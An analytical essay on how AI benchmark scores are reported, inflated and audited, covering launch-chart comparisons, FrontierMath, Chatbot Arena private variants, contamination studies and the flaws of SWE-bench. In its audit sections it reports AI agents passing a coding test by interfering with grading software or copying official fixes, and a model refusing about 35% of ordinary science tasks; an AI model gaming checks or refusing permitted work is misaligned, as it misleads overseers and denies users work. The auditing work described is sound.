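In late 2023 Greg Kamradt hid one sentence about San Francisco in a long collection of essays and asked models to find it. Claude 2.1, which accepted 200,000 tokens, often failed. Anthropic then reported that accuracy on its own version of the test rose from 27% to 98%, without any change to the model or its context window, when testers began the model's reply with a short phrase introducing the most relevant sentence.

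Finding one odd sentence soon became too easy, so testers made the task harder. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its reply to a particular one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but 73.8% on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. The older model accepted the longest conversations but was much less accurate on them, which a buyer could not have learned from the size of its context window. Companies did better here than they had with parameter counts, since they reported test results as well as the window size. But OpenAI wrote this test and reported no competitors' scores on it, and retrieving a passage is easier than reasoning about a whole book.

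### Attempts, prompts and opponents

Once companies competed on test scores, the way they ran the tests mattered too. In December 2023, Google launched Gemini Ultra with a reported score of 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 five sample questions with answers, then recorded one answer to each test question. Google had Gemini reason through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise, it used the model's ordinary single answer. Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both methods.

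| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one reply | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts and a vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points under one method and led by 2.7 under the other. The launch page compared Gemini's score under the second method with GPT-4's under the first, which made the lead 3.6 points. The page did name the methods, in small type beside the scores.

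Chan found similar comparisons in launches by Google's two main rivals over the next five months. In March 2024 Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old GPT-4 scores, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the tests where both had results. Even so, Chan thought from using the models that Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 available at its launch. In May OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, but the model had reasoned step by step before answering and the rivals on the chart had not. Under the same conditions as its rivals it scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

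In February 2025 OpenAI complained about a chart published by Elon Musk's company xAI, in which two versions of xAI's Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini on a 2025 mathematics competition for American high-school students. Grok's bars included a "cons@64" score, for which the model tried each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer. The chart left out o3-mini's cons@64 score. On first attempts, both versions of Grok scored below o3-mini at its highest setting. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared only OpenAI's own models.

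Having a model answer each question many times and vote on the answer can raise its score a great deal. Suppose a model always solves 15 of 30 questions, has a 60% chance of solving each of another 10, and never solves the last 5. With one attempt per question it averages 21 right, or 70%. With 64 attempts and a vote it gets about 25, or 83%, as long as its wrong answers vary between attempts. The same kind of vote raised IonQ's algorithmic-qubit scores. The higher figure fairly measures what the model can do with 64 times the computing, which few customers will pay for.

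Meta went further in April 2025 and submitted a different model. On the Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second with 1,417 points. The points work like chess ratings. A model rated $R_A$ should beat one rated $R_B$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it noted in small print, and released another version to the public. When the Arena's operators added the public version, it ranked 32nd. Meta admitted the difference, as Gizmo Tech Guru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) recounts. Some companies also tried out private variants on the Arena before choosing one to publish, a practice that auditors later examined.

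Five leading developers drew complaints of this kind in about a year and a half, so the practice was not limited to one company. We still don't know how common it is, because these cases became known through objections, and nobody has counted the launch charts from the same period that drew none. Chan considered outright fraud rare and specific claims about scores almost always correct. In all five cases the published number was true, but it was used to compare unlike things or described a model that customers could not get.

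### FrontierMath, from scandal to saturation

FrontierMath scores should have been harder to dispute. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 with new, unpublished problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Most rival models solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

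Around the time of that announcement, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that contributors, probably including some of the paper's named authors, had not known. Epoch published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could also see the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, but admitted that it could have told contributors an AI company was paying.

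When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch thought OpenAI's higher score might have come from better software around the model, more computing power, or different problems, since OpenAI had tested on 180 problems and Epoch on 290.

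The change of problems is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. A score of 25% on the earlier set of 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45. If Epoch's 290 problems included that set, apart from 10 that it had made public, o3 should have solved at least 35, or 12%, even if it failed every new problem. So the new problems explain the gap only if o3 solved almost none of them. OpenAI's research chief said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI described the version it sold as "tuned for speed", according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). Most likely, o3 could reach 25% with more computing power than customers had.

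The more damaging suspicion was that OpenAI's models did well because the company had the answers. Results on the problems whose solutions Epoch had held back could settle that, but the announcement and Epoch's 10% figure could not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the held-back problems with results on the others for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4, added in 2025, is the hardest set.

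| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Without access, the model scored 10 points lower on the easier tiers and 30 points higher on the hardest. Epoch judged neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 held-back problems, chance alone often produces a 10-point gap, so access may still have given a small advantage on the easier tiers. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight were among the 20 problems Epoch had held back. If access had not helped, three or four would be expected.

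Some of Epoch's own choices had made models look worse than they were. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens to work with, because they were increasingly running out. The same page gives xAI's Grok 4 a score of 2% in July 2025, when 8 of its 48 attempts hit technical errors, which usually counted as wrong answers. (xAI paid for that test, and Epoch kept the right to publish the result.)

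In May 2026 an AI-assisted review also flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The new version that Epoch released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, by the count on systems-analysis.ru. The errors had caused models to lose points for correct answers. After the corrections, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed much the same, Digital Applied (2026) reports.

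In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and declared the test saturated. The corrected version has 43 Tier 4 problems. If two are still public examples, as before, the score means 40 out of 41. Grok 4 had scored 2% 14 months earlier. OpenAI quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch as saying, "End of one era, start of another." Anthropic never had OpenAI's access, but its Claude Fable 5 had already reached 88%, so the ability to solve these problems did not depend on having seen the answers.

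Epoch's next test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two of the 68.

### Launch tables in late 2026

The Astra announcement gives test conditions in much more detail than the 2023 launches did, and some of its 17 footnotes change what the table means. On the new version of ExploitBench, for example, OpenAI reported 39% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, the 5.5% is an artifact of a limit on the number of steps, and Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. That reduces Astra's improvement from sevenfold to a little over threefold.

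According to another note, the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers. In the ARC Prize test that produced Astra's 99.9%, six effort levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the top score came from "high" rather than the highest level, "max". Picking the best of several runs adds some luck to a score. If six equally good runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average be about 1.3 points above their true level. That is much smaller than Astra's lead in most rows, but enough to decide the close ones.

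Thirteen of the forty rows in OpenAI's table have no rival's score. Some of these gaps have a good reason, since Anthropic's Fable models refuse most of the questions in three of the biology and chemistry tests. Astra wins 21 of the other 27 rows, ties one and loses five. But on the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the table gives Astra 67.0 and has a dash for Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest competitor. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 3 September, puts Fable 5.1 in the lead with 70. OpenAI may have finished its table before that score existed.

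OpenAI's next launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, came in November and emphasized cost, promising better results with fewer output tokens. Its nine main charts, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), plot scores against cost. One shows results from an internal test. Others come from companies that also buy AI models, including the coding company Cognition and the legal software company Harvey.

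A chart of score against cost is harder to game than a single score because a company can't hide how much computing it used. It also shows that price per token, an input metric, is misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of Fable's cost. The bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and Fable uses a great many at its highest setting.

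OpenAI chose to show Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, and Mowshowitz suspects it did so only to make Fable look expensive. Artificial Analysis found that Fable at this setting cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. It scored 65 on the firm's main index, against 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz says Fable also scores 62 at the next effort level down. The chart is accurate, but it compares Astra with a version of Fable that few customers would choose for routine work.

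Fable's safeguards complicate its scores too. When the model detects a request that might involve hacking or biology, it can hand the work to another Claude model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, mostly ordinary science questions, and that the testers calculated its results both with and without the substitute's answers. The test's leaderboard score for Fable 5.2 left out nine tasks that the substitute had worked on, an omission OpenAI disclosed. Artificial Analysis counts the substitute's answers, so its scores are closer to what a paying customer receives. OpenAI's September table took Fable's scores on two tests from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

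Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements instead of scores. It credits the models with designing three working electronic devices, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Memorized test answers can't explain these results, and a computer can easily check a formal proof. But the list leaves out how many attempts failed, and no rival model was given the same tasks. Like Apple's Photoshop demonstration, it proves that the product can do these particular things but is a poor basis for comparing it with another.

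Despite GPT-6.2's good scores, some early testers complained of unproductive loops, unfinished tasks and confusing answers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". The strongest evidence of a spec war would be of this sort, with a quality that users value falling behind as scores rise. It does not show that OpenAI sacrificed pleasantness for scores, since the company might have found pleasantness harder to train.

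### How composite indexes work

With so many tests, a buyer may prefer one combined number, and independent groups now publish several. Sellers gave the PR Rating to their own processors, whereas Artificial Analysis and Epoch run or collect the tests themselves. Both groups still have some ties to the companies they rate. xAI paid Epoch for the Grok 4 test, and Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind a week before GPT-6.2 came out.

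The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. The current version covers nine sets of tests, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). The weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in software, and model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 72.5, but if software counts for 60%, B wins by 73 to 72.

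Epoch's Capabilities Index uses a statistical model instead. It assumes that each AI model m has one ability θ, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty d and a steepness a, which together predict the score:

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(\theta_m-d_b)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Unlike an average, this method works even when a model has no results on some benchmarks. But it assumes a single ability, which the evidence on Claude's unusual profile already gave reason to doubt.

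In September 2026, the Artificial Analysis and Epoch indexes disagreed about which model was best. The table combines the Artificial Analysis scores that OpenAI published with the Epoch scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch index | Epoch index, software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 164 | 167 |
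| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 166 | 164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 162 | not given |

Astra was first on one index and 4.5 points behind on the other, where it barely improved on its predecessor. Mathematics accounts for part of the difference, since Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics-only index. Both results are defensible, and a company can quote whichever it prefers. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unfavorable one.

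By November the indexes agreed more closely. Epoch rated GPT-6.2 Astra level with Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Astra's results on the separate parts were less flattering. It had made no progress on Artificial Analysis' coding index, which OpenAI had included in its September table but not in its nine November charts. At maximum effort, it also guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly.

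Artificial Analysis also replaced its tests between the two launches. The old GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in September and about 57 on the new tests, though the model hadn't changed. Someone who compared the published scores, 61 and then 62, would think OpenAI had gained one point in those ten weeks, but on the same tests it had gained about five.

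## Audits of AI benchmark scores

Even the most detailed launch table doesn't show buyers whether a test's questions and grading were sound, or whether the model had seen the answers in training. Auditors try to find out, but their results are hard to judge without knowing how much a score can vary by chance.

### How much of a lead is luck

Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 independent tasks. A different 500 tasks of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, the typical size of that difference from the model's true level, is

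$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. Now suppose a rival, tested separately, scores 82%. Its score has about the same error, and because independent errors add as squares, the error of the gap between them is about 2.5 points. The two-point lead is smaller than that. Two equally good models would end up at least two points apart about 40% of the time.

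A paired comparison gives both models the same tasks and looks at the results task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, drop out, because they don't help to separate the two. If only model A solved b tasks and only model B solved c, then

$$\text{lead}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If model A scores 82% and model B scores 80% on the same 500 tasks, A solves 10 more tasks than B. If their successes were unrelated, they would get different results on about 154 tasks, and the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points. But strong models tend to fail the same hard tasks. If they get different results on only 14 tasks, with A solving 12 and B solving 2, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and chance would produce such a lopsided split only about 1% of the time. The two-point lead is then good evidence that A is better at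 this kind of task.

Launch tables give only total scores, without the detail readers need to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance. Researchers often skip this check too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks from academic conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

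The 1.8 points of variation is also a minimum. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, has 500 tasks, but they come from only 12 software projects. A model that knows one project well will do better on all of that project's tasks, so the score varies more than it would with 500 unrelated tasks.

### Fresh questions of equal difficulty

A longer test reduces the effect of luck on a score but does nothing about contamination. Companies train models on text from much of the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. The most direct check is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult, and see whether the score falls.

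Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, audited scores on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from AI. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After another quality check, the team removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8k's. The remaining 1,205 problems became GSM1k.

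"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" tested whether its new problems matched those in GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, solvers finished an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

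The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems, far more than chance would explain with 1,205 questions. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

Contamination was only part of the cause. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that models that gave GSM8k a higher probability tended to have larger score drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the test a fairly low probability, while a family of models with some GSM8k questions in its published training data hardly dropped. A company can fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by using the practice exercises Karpathy described or by choosing whichever version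 scores best.

The models had also done more than memorise answers. The small model Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as a model with 25 times its parameters.

### Models that write out the test

The newest study of this kind, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), found stronger evidence of memorisation. It tested four Chinese base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Some then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, and one reproduced a typing error from the original.

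The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the questions in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8k. DeepSeek's model did it for 9% and under 1%, respectively. The researchers then rescored each model across 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

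| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But marking every leaked question wrong is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On GSM8k, ERNIE scored 91.2%, or 17.2% after the adjustment. Those 17.2 points came from the 19.9% of questions that it did not write out, so it got 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the questions it did write out. If it would have scored 86% on the whole test without the leak, the leak added about 5 points instead of 74. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since the model may also have trained on questions that it didn't write out.

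The 16.6 points are therefore closer to an upper bound than an estimate. ERNIE led the second-placed model by 5.2 points, and a leak of this size may or may not account for the whole lead.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats two studies of finished models. The first took 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark and slightly changed their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0% but stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may simply be harder, a possibility that the GSM1k team worked to rule out in its own study.

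The second study looked for knowledge that a model could only have got from the test itself. Terminal-Bench, which gives a model jobs to do on a computer through typed commands, grades some jobs on rules that its instructions never mention. On a job that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes that the hidden grader allowed each voice. A music student might guess the usual ranges, so this example alone proves little. The model stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 jobs while working on them, compared with 1 for its predecessor. The study that the researchers were repeating has better evidence. When its testers edited a job's files to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

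The title's claim that leaks are accelerating has less support. It rests mainly on one model doing worse than its predecessor and on four base models that the researchers tested at about the same time.

### Picking the best of many private tries

Chatbot Arena seemed safe from memorisation because its voters bring new questions every day. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data covering two million of its comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some companies enter many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

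Publishing the best of several tries raises a score by luck alone, as with the effort levels in OpenAI's launch table. Singh's team showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points. If a company entered 27 equally good versions with errors of that size and kept the highest score, it would gain about 21 points on average. Under the Arena's formula, a 21-point lead over an equally good rival means winning only 53% of votes, but it is enough to pass several close competitors.

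In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new votes arrive. That is plausible, because the standard error shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave much larger gains, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these gains depended on a spread the researchers had picked themselves, which seems right.

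Picking the best version matters more when the versions differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. LMArena thinks the system is working as intended, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the best model for Arena voters may not be the best for other users. Singh's team trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data and tested them on 500 Arena-style prompts. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the 70% copy scored slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

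LMArena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided that test. This is a fair reason for caution about the exact numbers, although the test's rankings had closely matched the Arena's. The experiment matters because access to the data was unequal. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received under a third. Also, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

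Both sides had something at stake. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which sells competing models. LMArena says that access was not limited to the largest companies, since it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. In its first response, LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The software developer Simon Willison thought this missed the main point, because a company could still choose which version to release after seeing all the scores. LMArena then promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, its score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

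### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier test. Each task gives the model the code of a real open-source project and a report of a problem with it. The model must write a fix that passes hidden tests taken from the original human fix. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one.

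The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In about a third of the 138, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task's tests reject any solution that doesn't create a function with a particular name, although the problem description never mentions the name. In nearly a fifth of the 138, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

OpenAI audited only tasks that its model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure represents 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and there may be more faults among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already at 80.9%.

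But the models could pass some tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and on one it recalled release notes that described the detail missing from the task. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the field gained in six months. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini recited one task's description and fix when given only its ID. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that had leaked. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a gentler check, in which experts reveal a task's description piece by piece and note whether the model supplies details they have not yet shown.

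Unfair tests lower scores, while leaked fixes and weak tests raise them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which 7.8% of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. Nobody can work out a model's real ability by adding up these errors, because they affect different tasks and different models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed."

OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test by the data company Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken too. An independent audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from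 the projects' saved histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Repairing a coding test

In October 2026, Scale AI and the AI company Reflection published a repaired version of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Whenever they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

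Dan and colleagues also measured the effect of copying. One leading model had solved 351 tasks by copying the official fix from the internet. When the researchers blocked access to the fixes and ran the model again, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task test. Some AI agents had also passed by interfering with the software that graded them, so the new version grades each fix on a clean copy of the system.

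The table shows some of the new scores.

| System | Solved, all 642 tasks | 95% range | Solved, 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8 | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6 | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0 | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3 | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9 | 88.2% |

Fable's two-point lead over Astra on the hard tasks comes from a single task. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Sonnet 5 on the full set by less than the margin of error, but it solves 15 fewer of the 51 hard tasks, a gap too large to be luck. A buyer with difficult work who relied on the full score would choose the wrong one of these two models.

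### Faults across many benchmarks

SWE-bench received more attention than most benchmarks, so others might have similar faults that no one has found. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It read each task's instructions, setup and grading rules, looking for faults that would make the task unsolvable, and reported at least one in 25.7% of tasks. The share was 13% in mathematics (where answers are usually numbers), 21% in tests of AI agents, and 42% in tests of safety and alignment.

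An AI auditor makes mistakes, so the researchers checked a sample of 56 serious findings by hand. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If those rates held throughout, about 19% to 23% of all the tasks would be faulty. The auditor also missed faults, finding 14 of the 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had fixed on their own.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10% and changed the order of some models. Part of that rise could be misleading, because removing any tasks that models tend to fail will raise their scores. Wang and colleagues tested whether failed attempts had prompted the extra findings.

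Expert review doesn't prevent faults in AI benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an audit of two agent benchmarks that experts had already checked. Faults were far more common than people had assumed. Having five AI models audit 50 complex tasks cost under $15.

### How far the errors distort comparisons

For the best models, audits measured inflation ranging from roughly zero on fresh arithmetic problems to about 16 points where a model could copy answers during the test. Faulty tasks lower scores by something like 10% on the two coding tests. These errors are often several times larger than the leads that companies advertise, so Chan's advice to ignore gaps of under one point looks too lenient. Five points would be a safer threshold for coding tests that different companies ran themselves.

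The errors matter less for ranking models whose scores are far apart. If 16% of a test's tasks are impossible for everyone, every score falls by a similar proportion and the order stays the same. The order changes when a fault helps one model much more than another, as ERNIE's leaks may have. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores don't necessarily change the order of a leaderboard. When Epoch repaired FrontierMath, scores rose and the ranking stayed much the same.

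Similarly, contamination creates false progress only if the inflation grows over time. If every year's models gain the same 8 points from it, the trend line is too high but its slope is right. Growing inflation could have created false progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the 31 suspicious tasks were worth as much as six months of gains. But no plausible amount of inflation could explain the gains over longer periods, since the leading models now solve nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro's repaired tasks with the internet blocked.

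Much like contamination in AI benchmarks, a compiler can include a rule that recognises one test program and rewrites it to run faster. Regulators and testers later had to deal with this in Intel's case. The chip finishes the test sooner, but the buyer's programs run no faster. Similarly, training on Arena conversations doubled the win rate on Arena-style prompts but did not improve MMLU scores.

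Tuning an AI model can have wider benefits than writing a compiler rule for one program. The rule is useless elsewhere, but a model trained on thousands of school arithmetic problems does get better at arithmetic, as Phi-2 did. Tuning is also harder to check. A tester can switch off a compiler rule and rerun the program, but nobody can remove a single memorized item from a model, and companies keep most of their training data secret.

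### Whether a test measures what it names

Even if auditors removed every faulty task and every leak, the score might still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability a benchmark claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits they can't observe directly, such as personality, and benchmarks of "reasoning" have the same difficulty.

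For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers and recorded how each defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and supported its claims. About a fifth never defined what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured the intended ability. In 27%, the researchers picked at least some tasks because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle awkward ones.

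These figures are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, before most of the tests in today's launch tables. A test may work well even if its paper doesn't argue for its validity.

Audits can also miss scoring errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines only 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, so it can't detect failures that were scored as successes. OpenAI's audit of 138 hard tasks had the same limitation. Auditors also can't easily prove that a model is uncontaminated by test data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. The method that exposed ERNIE requires access to a base model, and the companies with the strongest models don't release theirs.

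A benchmark can rank models by something buyers don't need even if it has no flaws, and flaws don't always make its ranking wrong. Benchmark papers seldom help readers tell which kind of benchmark they have, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

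## Studies that compare AI scores with work done

Few benchmarks contain whole pieces of real work, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether higher scores still mean more useful models. If they don't, people using higher-scoring models should be getting little extra done. Most of the direct evidence comes from programming, because software companies already log nearly every step of it.

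### A trial that found a slowdown

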